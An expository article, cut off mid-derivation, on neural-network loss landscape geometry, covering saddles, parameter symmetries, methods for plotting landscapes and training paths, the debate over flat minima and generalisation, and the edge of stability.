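# Loss landscape geometry and the order in which neural networks learn features

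## The loss as a function of the parameters

A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters. Training means showing the network examples, measuring its mistakes with a single number, the loss, and changing the parameters to reduce the loss. If each parameter has its own axis and the loss is the height, the result is a surface called the loss landscape. The space beneath it has as many dimensions as the network has parameters, which means billions in a large language model. A training run follows a path across this surface from a random starting point to a low region, and the network learns some patterns in its data earlier than others. In *Loss Landscape Degeneracy and Stagewise Development in Transformers*, Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024) trained a small language model that first learned which word tends to follow which, then common longer phrases, and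 only then a mechanism for continuing a sequence that had already appeared in the same text. Researchers don't yet know why networks learn patterns in the order they do, or how much the shape of the loss landscape explains that order.

### Parameters, loss and optimiser

Most networks arrange their parameters in layers. A layer multiplies its input by a matrix of weights, adds a vector, and applies a fixed nonlinear function to each coordinate of the result. Each coordinate is a hidden unit (or neuron), and the units' values on a given input are the network's activations. A common nonlinear function is the ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. We write θ for all the parameters and f_θ(x) for the network's output on an input x.

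For a single example with correct answer y, the loss ℓ(f_θ(x), y) might be the squared difference between output and answer. For a language model, it is usually the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token (a word or a piece of one) that came next. The training loss is the average of ℓ over the training examples. The population loss is the average over everything the data source could produce, written L(θ) = E[ℓ(f_θ(x), y)] in *A Tale of Two Symmetries* (2025). Researchers can't compute that average exactly for real data, so they estimate it with a test loss, taken over examples they kept out of training. The training loss and the population loss therefore define two landscapes over the same parameter space. Some of the theory concerns the population loss, but training uses only the training examples.

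That procedure is usually some form of gradient descent. The gradient ∇L is the list of slopes, one for each parameter, and it points in the direction in which the loss rises fastest. Gradient descent steps the other way:

θ_{t+1} = θ_t − η∇L(θ_t)

The learning rate η sets the size of the step. The sequence of settings θ₀, θ₁, θ₂, … is the training trajectory.

Calculating the gradient over a whole dataset at every step would take too much computation, so in practice each step uses a small random sample, called a minibatch. *Symmetry-quotient Flatness and Generalization* (Miyagawa, 2026) analyses a version of stochastic gradient descent (SGD) in which each step draws B examples with replacement and uses the average of their gradients. The expected value of this average is the full-dataset gradient, but on any one step it is off by a random amount, called minibatch noise. This noise shrinks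 as B grows, and it can make two runs from the same starting point drift apart.

Adaptive optimisers change the size of each parameter's step, which alters the path training takes across the loss landscape but not the landscape itself. Adam, a standard choice for language models, keeps running averages of each parameter's recent gradients and of their squares, and divides the first average by the square root of the second. Parameters with consistently small gradients therefore move about as far per step as parameters with large ones.

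Researchers rarely keep the whole trajectory. Instead, they save copies of the parameters, called checkpoints, at intervals. Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *What Do Language Models Learn and When?*, used about twenty checkpoints per model, covering up to the first trillion tokens of training. If two changes happen between the same two neighbouring checkpoints, researchers can't tell from the checkpoints which came first.

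### A landscape with two parameters

One small example has most of the features of the landscape that matter later:

L(u, v) = ½(1 − uv)²

One of the smallest two-layer networks has an input that is always 1. The first layer multiplies the input by u, the second multiplies the result by v, and the correct output is 1. *Product-Stability* (Gan, 2026) studies the general family, in which the loss is any function of the product of two parameters, and also interprets it as a two-layer linear model with a single neuron.

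The two slopes are −v(1 − uv) in the u direction and −u(1 − uv) in the v direction. Both are zero at the origin and wherever uv = 1. Because slopes alone can't distinguish a valley floor from a mountain pass, we also need the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives. For this loss, its diagonal entries are v² and u², and both off-diagonal entries are 2uv − 1. The eigenvalues of the Hessian are the curvatures of the surface along its principal directions. The surface bends upward where the eigenvalue is positive and downward where it is negative.

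At the origin the eigenvalues are +1 and −1. The loss falls as you move away from the origin along the line u = v and rises as you move away along u = −v. A point with zero gradient and both positive and negative eigenvalues is a saddle point. *Universal Sharpness Dynamics in Neural Network Training* (2023) also finds a saddle at the origin of a larger model related to the example, in which a matrix and a vector replace u and v, so the saddle isn't an artefact of having only two parameters.

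Close to a saddle the gradient is tiny, so the steps are too. With a starting point of (0.01, 0.01) and a learning rate of 0.1, the loss begins at 0.4999, is still 0.490 after 24 steps, and falls to about 0.02 after another 30. The first stretch, in which the loss hardly changes, is called a plateau. Both u and v grow nearly tenfold during it, but a plot of the loss alone doesn't show this.

The loss reaches its minimum of zero wherever uv = 1. These minima form a hyperbola with two branches. At any point on this curve, the two curvatures are u² + v² perpendicular to the curve and 0 along it. The sharpness, which is the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian, is therefore u² + v². It is 2 at (1, 1) and 100.01 at (10, 0.1), and it grows without limit further out along the curve.

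Sharpness decides how large a step the optimiser can take. Near a minimum with sharpness λ, one step of gradient descent multiplies the distance from the valley floor by 1 − ηλ. If η is larger than 2/λ, that factor is below −1, and the parameters jump back and forth across the valley in growing leaps. So a run near (1, 1) can tolerate a learning rate up to 1, whereas near (10, 0.1) the limit is about 0.02. (Real networks often train right at this limit, in the regime that *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability* (2021) describes.)

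The flat direction along the valley is degenerate, meaning the parameters can change in that direction with little or no change in the loss. A zero eigenvalue of the Hessian indicates degeneracy but doesn't fully describe it. For example, the functions w⁴ and 0 both have zero second derivative at w = 0, but w⁴ rises on either side while 0 stays flat. Hoogland and colleagues criticize Hessian measurements in general for this reason, since counting zero eigenvalues doesn't distinguish the two cases.

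### Many parameters, one function

The points (1, 1) and (10, 0.1) give the same function, though their sharpness differs by a factor of fifty. Multiplying u by any nonzero number c and dividing v by c leaves their product unchanged. Networks of practical size also have this rescaling symmetry. Because ReLU(cz) = c·ReLU(z) for every positive c, multiplying a hidden unit's incoming weights by c and dividing its outgoing weights by c doesn't change the network's output.

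In *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets*, Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues (2017) used the symmetry to challenge a popular hypothesis that networks at flat minima do better on new data because the minima are flat. They proved that, for a ReLU network with one hidden layer, any minimum with a nonzero Hessian has equivalent minima whose largest curvature is arbitrarily large. Networks at equivalent minima make identical predictions on every input, so raw sharpness alone can't explain why a network generalises.

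One remedy is to treat all equivalent parameter settings as a single point and measure curvature in the resulting space. Dong and Cheng (2026), in *Quotient Geometry, Effective Curvature, and Implicit Bias in Simple Shallow Neural Networks*, do this for networks with one hidden layer, and Miyagawa builds a theory of generalisation on the same idea. In the two-parameter example, only the product z = uv affects the output. As a function of z, the loss is ½(1 − z)², which has curvature 1 everywhere, and (1, 1) and (10, 0.1) are both the point z = 1.

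Treating the loss as a function of the output z = uv is enough to study what the network computes, but it leaves out information about how the network learns, because the optimiser adjusts u and v rather than z directly. For example, the points (u, v) = (10, 0.05) and (0.707, 0.707) both give an output of 0.5 and a loss of 0.125. After one step of gradient descent with a learning rate of 0.01, the output from the first point is 1.00, the correct answer, while the output from the second is only 0.505. By Gan's update formula, the change in z is approximately proportional to u² + v², so two networks with the same output can learn at speeds that differ by a factor of a hundred. The gap also depends on the optimiser. With the same learning rate, Adam's first step would take the outputs to about 0.60 and 0.51.

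The other widespread symmetry is permutation. A network with one hidden layer computes a sum, f(x) = Σ aᵢσ(wᵢ·x), with one term for each hidden unit, where wᵢ holds the unit's incoming weights, aᵢ is its outgoing weight and σ is the nonlinear function. Because the order of the terms doesn't affect the sum, swapping two units along with all their weights moves the parameters to a different point in the landscape without changing the function. *Hyper-Representations* (2024) counts the resulting copies of each solution, with each hidden layer of N units contributing a factor of N!, the number of ways to order N things. Ten units give 3,628,800 copies, and 128 units give more than 10²¹⁵.

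Unlike rescaling, which produces a continuous valley, permutation produces separate copies and so adds no flat directions. It does add saddles, as *A Tale of Two Symmetries* notes, citing earlier work. If two hidden units have identical weights, their gradients are also identical, and plain gradient descent will never separate them. The lowest-loss point with the two units kept identical has zero gradient in the full landscape, and it is a saddle if letting them differ would lower the loss.

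Transformers, the architecture behind current language models, have further symmetries in their attention layers, which move information between positions in a text. An attention layer compares positions using two weight matrices, and one can multiply the first by any invertible matrix and cancel the effect by adjusting the second. Zhao, Walters and Yu (2025) survey these cases in *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* and attribute much of the degeneracy in the landscapes of large networks to symmetry. The rest of the degeneracy depends on the data and on what the network has learned so far.

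### When a network has acquired a feature

Here, a feature is a pattern in the data that the network has learned to represent or use. To say that a network learns one feature before another, a researcher needs to determine when in training it learns each, and there are several ways to do this.

The simplest way to tell when a model learns a skill is to watch its behaviour. Liu and colleagues give language models short tasks, such as turning "run" into "running", and date each skill by the first checkpoint at which accuracy passes a threshold. The threshold can be fixed, say 80 per cent correct, or relative, say half of the model's best score. A model whose best score on a task is 30 per cent passes the relative threshold at 15 per cent but never passes the fixed one. Liu and colleagues found that the order of skills was consistent across models under fixed thresholds but not under relative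 ones, so their main result depends on the choice of threshold.

Researchers can also look inside the network for a component that performs the task. The best-known example is the induction head, a part of an attention layer that finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and raises the probability of the token that followed that occurrence. Researchers can score each head for this pattern at every checkpoint and note when the score rises.

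A third method is to look for a direction in the space of activations. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, considers the activations at the last word of the unfinished sentence "The keys on the table ...". If a probe, which is a simple linear test on those activations, reliably predicts whether the subject is plural, the network represents grammatical number in some form. But the network may not use this information. Levine points out that a probe may pick up something merely correlated with what the network uses. Testing whether the network uses it requires an intervention, which is to overwrite that part of the activation with its value from another sentence and check whether the next word changes from "are" to "is".

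Different methods of testing what a network has learned can give different results. Park, Okawa and colleagues (2024), in *Emergence of Hidden Capabilities*, trained small image generators on large red circles, large blue circles and small red circles, then asked for small blue circles, which were not in the training set. By altering a model's internal activations, they could get it to produce small blue circles well before it produced any from an ordinary prompt. The ability to combine size with colour therefore appeared earlier in training when tested by intervention than when tested by prompting.

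Internal criteria can also distinguish networks that no behavioural test could. *Not all solutions are created equal* (2026) describes a simple way to construct such networks by duplicating a hidden unit and halving the outgoing weights of both copies. This leaves the output unchanged on every input but increases the number of units that respond to the same pattern as the original unit.

This kind of disagreement can reverse the order in which features appear to be learned. For example, a probe might detect feature A at step 1,000 and feature B at step 2,000, while B starts to affect the output at step 3,000 and A only at step 5,000. Both orders are correct, so a claim about order is hard to interpret unless it specifies the test used.

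The most common claim is that networks have a simplicity bias, a tendency to learn simpler functions before, or instead of, more complex ones. Liu and colleagues note that the literature often doesn't define "simple" precisely, and the two-parameter example suggests one reason to be careful. The same function, with the same loss, was one step from the answer at one point in the landscape and hundreds of steps away at another, so the network's position mattered as well as the difficulty of the task. We therefore need to find out what shape the training path has, and whether that shape explains the order in which features are learned or both follow from something else, such as the statistics of the data.

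## Pictures of the loss landscape and their distortions

Nobody can draw a surface over millions of dimensions, so most pictures of a loss landscape are slices. A researcher chooses a line or plane through parameter space, calculates the loss at points on it, and ignores every other direction. The choice of slice strongly affects what appears, and some striking features come from the method rather than the network.

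### The straight line from start to finish

The simplest slice needs only two checkpoints. Goodfellow, Vinyals and Saxe (2014), in *Qualitatively characterizing neural network optimization problems*, took the parameters before training, θ₀, and after it, θ_T, and calculated the training loss at evenly spaced points on the line between them:

θ(α) = (1 − α)θ₀ + αθ_T, for α from 0 to 1

Goodfellow and colleagues found little sign of the optimiser getting stuck in local minima (low points with higher ground all around), although many researchers at the time thought this made neural networks hard to train. For most of their seven models, the loss fell smoothly along the whole line, in a nearly convex curve (shaped like the inside of a bowl). A convolutional network, a type designed for images, had one wide but low barrier near the start. Another model had a poor local minimum on its line, but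 the actual training path went around it. The team concluded that these tasks are "relatively easy to optimize".

The two-parameter network of the previous section gives the same kind of curve. On the line from (0.01, 0.01) to (1, 1), its loss is 0.500 at the start, 0.436 a quarter of the way along, 0.277 at halfway and 0.094 at three quarters. Gradient descent follows this line exactly, because u and v start equal and stay equal, but the plot doesn't show how long it spends on each part. The 24-step plateau takes up nearly half of the run but only the first 9 per cent of the line.

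A straight line can also cross a ridge that a curved path would avoid. The points (1, 1) and (10, 0.1) lie in the same zero-loss valley, yet the loss halfway along the straight line between them is 2.05, four times the loss of the untrained network. Yu and Morozov (2026), in *Neural network optimization strategies and the topography of the loss landscape*, get around this by bending the line. Their algorithm starts from the straight line between two trained networks ω_i and ω_j and adds sine curves that vanish at both ends:

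ω(t) = tω_i + (1 − t)ω_j + Σ b_n sin(nπt)

It then adjusts the coefficients b_n, usually ten of them, to lower the total loss along the path. The tests used networks with roughly ten thousand parameters trained on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, so the work is an example of current technique but weak evidence about large models.

Goodfellow and colleagues' smooth curve mostly disappears in larger networks. Frankle (2020), in *Revisiting "Qualitatively Characterizing Neural Network Optimization Problems"*, reproduced it on MNIST, then tried two convolutional networks on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, and a 50-layer one on ImageNet, a much larger photograph set. For the CIFAR-10 networks, the test loss stayed near its starting value along most of the line. For the ImageNet network, the loss was measured at 100 points and did not drop until the very end. Frankle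 also drew lines to the final parameters from later checkpoints. On CIFAR-10, lines from checkpoints after about iteration 16 of 62,560 crossed a barrier of higher loss, which disappeared only for checkpoints after iteration 2,000 in one network and 8,000 in the other. Frankle suggests that either the optimiser's early steps make the remaining problem harder, or a line from an untrained network is a trivial test because almost any direction improves on random guessing.

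*Plateau in Monotonic Linear Interpolation* (2022) attributes the long flat stretch to the biases, the vectors that layers add after multiplying by their weights. The stretch may therefore not reflect a plateau in training, although it looks like one. For example, suppose a ten-layer ReLU network has a bias only in its last layer, and its initial values are small enough to ignore. At a fraction α of the way along the line, every weight and bias is α times its final size. The signal from the input passes through ten layers of weights, so it is scaled by α¹⁰, while the bias is scaled only by α. Halfway along, the bias is at half its final strength and the signal is at about a thousandth. The network's output therefore hardly depends on its input until near the end of the line, whatever happened during training.

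Lucas, Bae and colleagues (2021), in *Analyzing Monotonic Linear Interpolation in Neural Network Loss Landscapes*, asked when the loss never rises along the line. As α goes from 0 to 1, the network's output traces a curve. They proved that squared-error loss can't rise if the direction of this curve turns by less than 90 degrees in total. In practice, whether the loss rose depended heavily on the optimiser. They trained small classifiers with batch normalisation, which rescales each unit's inputs to a standard mean and spread within a minibatch. With SGD, the loss rose somewhere along the line for none of these classifiers at learning rates up to 0.1, but for 83 per cent at a rate of 1. With Adam, it rose for 17 per cent at 0.001 and for all of them at 0.03. These figures include only networks that reached a low training loss, so a rise along the line didn't mean that training had failed.

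Lucas and colleagues also drew lines to the same trained network from unrelated random starting points, and got the same behaviour as from the real one. If the curve looks much the same from a starting point the network never had, it can't contain much information about how that network learned. Vlaar and Frankle (2021), in *What Can Linear Interpolation of Neural Network Loss Landscapes Tell Us?*, varied the data, initialisation, optimiser and architecture, and found that the shape of the curve didn't track changes in test accuracy.

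### Random planes and filter normalisation

A plane shows more than a line. The usual recipe is to start at the trained parameters θ*, draw two random directions δ and η with one random number per parameter, and plot

f(α, β) = L(θ* + αδ + βη)

over a grid of values of α and β. This is expensive, since a grid of 100 by 100 points needs 10,000 evaluations of the loss.

The plot also depends on the size of the weights. Adding 0.1 to a weight of 10 does almost nothing, but adding it to a weight of 0.01 may ruin the network. Li, Xu and colleagues (2017) showed how misleading this can be in *Visualizing the Loss Landscape of Neural Nets*. They trained a nine-layer network on CIFAR-10 with minibatches of 128 images and again with 8,192, and plotted the loss along the line through the two solutions. The small-batch minimum looked wide and the large-batch minimum looked sharp. When they repeated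 the experiment with weight decay, a penalty that shrinks the weights, the small-batch minimum looked sharp and the large-batch minimum looked wide. The small-batch network did better on test images both times. The plots changed because the size of the weights had changed. In each case the network with smaller weights looked sharper, even though batch normalisation made the size of the weights irrelevant to the networks' outputs.

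Their remedy, filter normalisation, gives the random direction the same scale as the network. A filter is the group of weights that produces one output channel of a convolutional layer, or one neuron in an ordinary layer. Write θ_{i,j} for the j-th filter of layer i, and d_{i,j} for the matching part of a random direction d. Before plotting, replace

d_{i,j} ← (d_{i,j} / ‖d_{i,j}‖) · ‖θ_{i,j}‖

where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of squares. A step of α = 0.1 along one direction then changes every filter by 10 per cent of its own size, whether its weights are large or small.

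Li and colleagues used these plots to study skip connections, which add the input of a group of layers to its output so that the signal can bypass them. They trained networks of 20, 56 and 110 layers on CIFAR-10, with skip connections (ResNets) and without. At 20 layers, skip connections made little difference, and both plots showed a smooth bowl. Without skip connections, the 56-layer plot had large regions where the downhill direction didn't point towards the minimum, and the 110-layer plot was even steeper and more irregular. With skip connections, the region of low loss had almost the same width and shape at 110 layers as at 20. Widening the layers also smoothed the surface. The plots fit what happens in training, since SGD couldn't train a 156-layer network that had no skip connections.

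A random plane can pick up large differences between architectures, but it is much worse at showing degeneracy. Li and colleagues note that the curvatures in such a plot are weighted averages of the curvatures of the full landscape. Suppose a network has a million parameters, with curvature 100 in a hundred directions and zero in the rest. Nearly every random direction of length 1 then has a curvature of about 100 × 100 / 1,000,000 = 0.01, so the plot is a shallow round bowl. A landscape with curvature 0.01 in every direction, and no degeneracy, would give almost the same picture.

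A saddle can look like a minimum for the same reason. If one of those hundred curvatures were −100 instead of +100, the average would still be positive and the plot would still usually show a bowl, even though the loss falls steeply in that one direction. Li and colleagues checked for this by computing the largest and smallest Hessian eigenvalues at each point of their plots. Where the surface looked convex, the negative eigenvalues were tiny compared with the positive ones. In one network, they were less than 1 per cent of the largest positive eigenvalue across a wide region. This is good evidence that the bowls around trained networks are real. But training escapes a saddle slowly when the negative curvature is slight, so a small ratio doesn't rule out the kind of saddle that could cause a plateau.

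Filter normalisation also fails in some networks. Gabdullin (2024), in *Investigating generalization capabilities of neural networks by means of loss landscapes*, reports plots in which the loss grows so large away from the centre that nothing else is visible. Filter normalisation limits how much each filter changes, but doesn't limit the layers' outputs. Batch normalisation doesn't reliably prevent this when a network is in normal use, because the network then applies averages stored during training, which no longer fit the changed weights. In that mode, with random directions, the problem appeared in four convolutional networks (LeNet, AlexNet, SqueezeNet and ResNet) but not in MobileNet or a vision transformer. Recalculating the averages at every point of the plot fixed the problem for ResNet but not for the other three. Leaving the batch-normalisation parameters untouched, as Li and colleagues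 had advised, didn't help, perhaps partly because Gabdullin's plots cover a much wider region.

### Projecting the training path

Random directions are nearly useless for plotting the training path itself. Li and colleagues give the typical cosine between two random directions in n dimensions as √(2/(πn)), or about 0.00016 for a network with 25 million parameters. If the path moves mainly in a few directions, a random plane is almost perpendicular to all of them, so the plot shows little movement.

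They therefore chose the plane from the path. The method is principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the direction in which a set of points varies most, then the perpendicular direction that accounts for most of the remaining variation, and so on. It goes as follows:

1. Save checkpoints θ₀, θ₁, …, θ_n and subtract the final one from each.
2. Apply PCA to these differences and keep the first two directions.
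3. Use each checkpoint's position along the two directions as its coordinates in the plot.
4. Calculate the loss on a grid across the plane to draw the contours.

*GradVis* (Chatzimichailidis, Pfreundt and colleagues, 2019) is a software toolbox that plots a network's training path over a plane in parameter space. It plots each checkpoint at the loss of its projection onto the plane, which is a different network from the one that training produced. Where the path is far from the plane, the plotted loss can differ greatly from the true loss.

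For nine-layer networks on CIFAR-10, Li and colleagues found that two components captured between 40 and 90 per cent of the variation in the training path. They took this as direct evidence that training paths are extremely low-dimensional, and suggested that wide, nearly convex regions of the landscape cause this.

However, a path with no landscape under it gives similar numbers. Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein (2018), in *PCA of high dimensional random walks with comparison to neural network training*, worked out what PCA does to a random walk, in which every step is independent of the ones before. For a long walk in many more dimensions than it has steps, the share of the variance in component k is

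ρ_k = 6 / (π²k²)

This gives 61 per cent of the variance for the first component and 15 per cent for the second, or 76 per cent together, well inside Li and colleagues' range. The first 12 components hold about 95 per cent. The walk also looks smooth, because its position along component k after t of n steps is proportional to cos(πkt/n). The first two components together therefore trace a parabola. A simulated walk of 1,000 steps in 10,000 dimensions matched the formulas closely.

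In a very high-dimensional space, random steps are almost perpendicular to one another, so the squared distance between two points on the walk is proportional to the number of steps between them. All such walks therefore have nearly the same shape, which is why PCA produces nearly the same picture each time.

Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein then compared this with a 50-layer ResNet trained on ImageNet for 150,000 steps. Its projected path looked much like the random walk, but the first component held more of the variance than a pure random walk predicts, especially late in training. This means the network kept drifting in a consistent direction. The drift is real information, and comparing the path with a random walk can detect it, so Chatzimichailidis and colleagues went too far when they concluded from the random-walk result that PCA plots of training are "useless". But without that comparison,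 a smooth arc and a high percentage of explained variance aren't evidence of anything.

The choice of directions also affects how much of the motion in degenerate, or flat, directions a plot shows. Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein analysed a random walk inside a bowl, which is closer to SGD near a minimum. In a steep direction the slope soon pushes the walk back, but in a flat one it can keep wandering, so after enough steps the flattest directions dominate the PCA plot. Chatzimichailidis and colleagues plot the path along the two Hessian eigenvectors with the largest eigenvalues. For a LeNet trained on CIFAR-10, their plot shows the path moving along the gradient into a valley, whereas PCA of the same run shows a spiral. These eigenvectors are the most sharply curved directions, so the plot leaves out the motion in flat directions that PCA exaggerates.

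### Whether flat minima generalise better

Researchers made many of these plots to settle an argument about generalisation, a network's performance on data it hasn't seen. Hochreiter and Schmidhuber proposed in 1997 that flat minima generalise better than sharp ones. *Understanding Generalization through Visualizations* (2019) gives an intuitive reason. A small change to a classifier's parameters slightly moves the boundary it draws between classes. If the boundary passes close to the training examples, this puts some of them on the wrong side and raises the loss, so the minimum is sharp. At a flat minimum, the boundary leaves a wide margin around the training examples, so new examples that resemble them are likely to fall on the correct side too.

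The rescaling argument of Dinh and colleagues, described in the previous section, is a problem for most definitions of flatness, because rescaling can make a flat minimum arbitrarily sharp without changing the network's predictions or margins. They add that a change of coordinates can have the same effect. If a parameter w has loss ½w², the curvature is 1, but substituting w = 10s and treating s as the parameter gives a loss of 50s² and a curvature of 100.

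The natural reply is to measure flatness in a way that rescaling can't change. *A Reparameterization-Invariant Flatness Measure for Deep Neural Networks* (2019) proposes one such measure, and filter normalisation is a simpler approach. In Li and colleagues' filter-normalised plots, weight decay no longer reversed which minima looked sharper. The large-batch minima were slightly sharper with or without it, and these networks also had higher test error. This answers the objection that flatness is only a matter of units, although a correlation across a few dozen plots doesn't show that flatness causes good generalisation.

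More recent evidence against the idea that flatter minima generalise better doesn't depend on rescaling. In *Sharp Minima Can Generalize*, Fan, Sandlund and Ko (2025) compared a network trained on 60 MNIST images with one trained on all 60,000. They measured both in the loss landscape of the 60 images, which both networks classify well. They defined flatness as the volume of the surrounding basin rather than the largest Hessian eigenvalue. To estimate this volume, they moved away from the minimum in 500 random filter-normalised directions, recorded the distance r at which the training loss reached 0.1, and averaged rⁿ, where n is the number of parameters. The network trained on 60 images had by far the larger basin, but it classified about 68 per cent of test images correctly, against 98 per cent for the other.

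The average of rⁿ depends almost entirely on the longest of the 500 distances, so one atypical direction could inflate it. Fan and colleagues checked this for MNIST and found that the mean and minimum distances gave the same ranking. They argue that good solutions already exist in the landscape of a small dataset, but their basins are so small that training never finds them, and that more data shrinks the basins of poor solutions faster than those of good ones, until the good ones have the largest basins.

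They don't claim that sharpness is helpful in itself. When they kept the dataset fixed and added mislabelled images to the training, the minima were sharp and generalised badly. When they varied the batch size, or used sharpness-aware minimisation, an optimiser that lowers the worst loss in a small neighbourhood, the flatter minima did better. Flatness therefore seems to be a fair guide for comparing optimisers on the same data, but a poor one for comparing networks trained on different data. Yu and Morozov's results fit the first case, since a curvature-based optimiser run for a long time reached deeper and more isolated minima than SGD, and those networks did worse on test images. *A Function-Centric Perspective on Flat and Sharp Minima* (2025) adds that in synthetic tasks both sharp and flat networks can generalise perfectly, and attributes the difference in sharpness to the shape of the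 boundary each network has to learn.

In one experiment, Fan and colleagues trained a small network on arithmetic modulo 97, where numbers wrap round to zero after 96, using a third of all possible examples. Between 500 and 5,000 passes through the data, the training loss barely changed, but test accuracy rose sharply and the basin shrank steadily. The training data stayed the same throughout, and so did the landscape, so the network had moved from a larger basin to a smaller one. Fan and colleagues suggest that the network reaches the solution with the large basin first because it's easier to find. If so, geometry would set the order of learning, but they didn't test this by changing the size of either basin, and they didn't see a similar shrinkage on MNIST.

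## Curvature along the training path

The eigenvalues of the Hessian measure curvature more directly than a slice does, and researchers can track them from one checkpoint to the next. In many networks, the largest eigenvalue, called the sharpness, rises during training until it reaches the limit for stable training at the given learning rate, and then stays there. The training path therefore depends on the learning rate as well as the landscape, because the learning rate helps determine which regions a run can enter.

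### Measuring curvature without the Hessian

A network with 170 million parameters has a Hessian with about 3 × 10¹⁶ entries, far too many to store. Researchers instead calculate what the Hessian H does to a single vector v. This Hessian-vector product is the rate at which the gradient changes as the parameters move along v:

Hv ≈ [∇L(θ + εv) − ∇L(θ)] / ε, for a small number ε

The software that computes gradients can also compute Hv exactly, with about as much computation as one more gradient. In the two-parameter network, with v = (1, 0) and ε = 0.001, the gradient is zero at the minimum (1, 1) and (0.001, 0.001001) at (1.001, 1). Dividing the difference by ε gives Hv ≈ (1, 1), the first column of the Hessian.

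Power iteration repeatedly multiplies a vector by H and rescales the result to length 1. Each multiplication stretches the vector most along the eigenvector whose eigenvalue is largest in absolute value, so the vector turns towards that eigenvector. In the example, a second multiplication turns (1, 1) into (2, 2), which gives the sharpness of 2. The Lanczos algorithm extracts more information from the same products by keeping the vectors v, Hv, H²v and so on, making them perpendicular to one another, and working out how H acts on the space they span. This gives a small matrix whose largest and smallest eigenvalues soon approach those of H.

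Even so, *A Scalable Measure of Loss Landscape Curvature for Analyzing the Training Dynamics* (Kalra, Gagnon-Audet and colleagues, 2026) notes that these methods can take hundreds of products and sometimes fail to converge, and that the fast attention code in modern language models often doesn't support second derivatives. Most studies have therefore used networks of about ten million parameters. The paper proposes an alternative that takes less computation, called critical sharpness. It is defined as λ_c = 2/η_c, where η_c is the smallest learning rate at which a step in the direction of the next update raises the loss. Finding η_c usually takes only five or six evaluations of the loss.

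For plain gradient descent on a quadratic loss, critical sharpness is an average of the Hessian's eigenvalues, weighted by the squared size of the gradient along each eigenvector. It can be far below the true sharpness. If the gradient has size 1 along a direction of curvature 100 and size 3 along a direction of curvature 1, the critical sharpness is (100 + 9)/10 = 10.9.

The eigenvalues of a trained network's loss Hessian typically form a large bulk near zero, with a few large positive outliers. Some eigenvalues are negative, but they are much smaller in magnitude than the outliers. The bulk includes the eigenvalues of the degenerate directions that come from symmetry.

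Cai, Huang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Does LLM Pre-Training Typically Occur at the Edge of Stability?* that the negative eigenvalues are hard to measure because researchers usually run Lanczos on a single minibatch. Suppose one minibatch has curvatures of 1 and −1 in two directions, and another has −1 and 1. Their average curvature is zero in both directions, but each minibatch has a smallest eigenvalue of −1. Single-minibatch measurements therefore exaggerate negative curvature. Cai and colleagues avoid this bias with a version of power iteration that draws fresh minibatches.

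### The limit on the step size

The limit of 2/η on the sharpness follows from a short calculation. Suppose that, along one eigenvector, the loss is ½λe², where e is the distance from the lowest point. The slope is λe, so one step of gradient descent gives

e_{t+1} = e_t − ηλe_t = (1 − ηλ)e_t

and after t steps the error is (1 − ηλ)ᵗ times its starting value. If ηλ is between 0 and 1, the error shrinks smoothly. Between 1 and 2, it changes sign at every step but still shrinks. Above 2, it grows.

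On a quadratic loss, the errors along different eigenvectors don't affect one another, so the sharpest direction limits the learning rate for the whole network. *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability*, by Cohen, Kaur and colleagues, gives an example with curvatures of 20 and 1. At a learning rate of 0.09, each step multiplies the two errors by −0.8 and 0.91, so both shrink. At 0.11, it multiplies them by −1.2 and 0.89, so the run diverges along the sharp direction while converging along the flat one.

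Cohen and colleagues show that standard momentum, which adds a fraction β of the previous step to the current one, raises the limit to (2 + 2β)/η, or 3.8/η when β is 0.9. For Adam, the limit applies to the preconditioned sharpness, which is the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian after rescaling each parameter the way Adam rescales its steps. *A Rod Flow Model for Adam at the Edge of Stability* (2026) gives this limit as (2/η)(1 + β₁)/(1 − β₁), where β₁ sets how slowly Adam's running average of gradients changes. The limit is 38/η when β₁ is 0.9. The ordinary sharpness has no such limit under Adam and can keep rising.

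In the two-parameter network, a learning rate of 0.5 gives a sharpness limit of 4. Gradient descent can't settle at minima where the sharpness, u² + v², is above 4, which are those further along the valley than about (1.93, 0.52). From (2, 0.6), gradient descent with extremely small steps would slide to a nearby minimum with a sharpness of 4.15. With η = 0.5, it jumps back and forth across the valley, and the loss rises from 0.020 to 0.031 over the first five steps. The jumps then shrink, and the run moves along the valley to a flatter minimum at about (1.85, 0.54), where the sharpness is 3.70.

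### Progressive sharpening and the edge of stability

Training a real network usually pushes the sharpness up towards the limit. Cohen and colleagues call this progressive sharpening. They trained a network with two hidden layers of 200 units on 5,000 CIFAR-10 images, using all of them at every step. They chose a learning rate small enough to put the limit at 600, which the sharpness never reached. With squared-error loss, the sharpness rose throughout training apart from a brief dip at the start. In a larger convolutional network, trained with steps small enough to approximate a continuous path, it rose from 6.3 to a peak of 2,227.6.

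They don't know why this happens. The effect is weaker in wide or shallow networks and on easy tasks. With cross-entropy loss (the negative log probability of the correct answer), the sharpness usually falls near the end of training. When a classifier is already confident about an example, little loss remains and the curvature of the loss function is close to zero.

When the same small network trained at a learning rate of 0.01, the sharpness reached the limit of 200 well before the end of training. The parameters then began to oscillate along the sharpest eigenvector, as the quadratic calculation predicts. For about 215 steps the oscillation was too small to affect the loss much, and then the loss spiked. But the run didn't diverge. It entered a regime called the edge of stability, in which the sharpness stayed at or just above 200 and the loss fluctuated from step to step but kept falling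 over longer stretches.

To check that the learning rate was limiting the sharpness, Cohen and colleagues lowered the rate partway through a run, which raised the limit from 200 to 300. The sharpness immediately began rising and stopped at the new limit. A small enough learning rate keeps a run from reaching the edge, but training takes longer. In one comparison, training took 3,700 steps at such a rate and 1,000 at a larger rate, where the run did reach the edge.

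### How the oscillation lowers the sharpness

Damian, Nichani and Lee (2023) explained why the sharpness stops rising at the limit and named the mechanism self-stabilisation. *Edge Flow* (Marion, 2026) gives a short derivation. The run alternates between two points on opposite sides of a valley, θ̄ + aq and θ̄ − aq, where θ̄ is the centre, q is the sharpest eigenvector, and a is half the distance between the two points. The sharpness at the centre is λ.

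1. When λ rises above 2/η, each step multiplies a by ηλ − 1, which is greater than 1, so the jumps widen.
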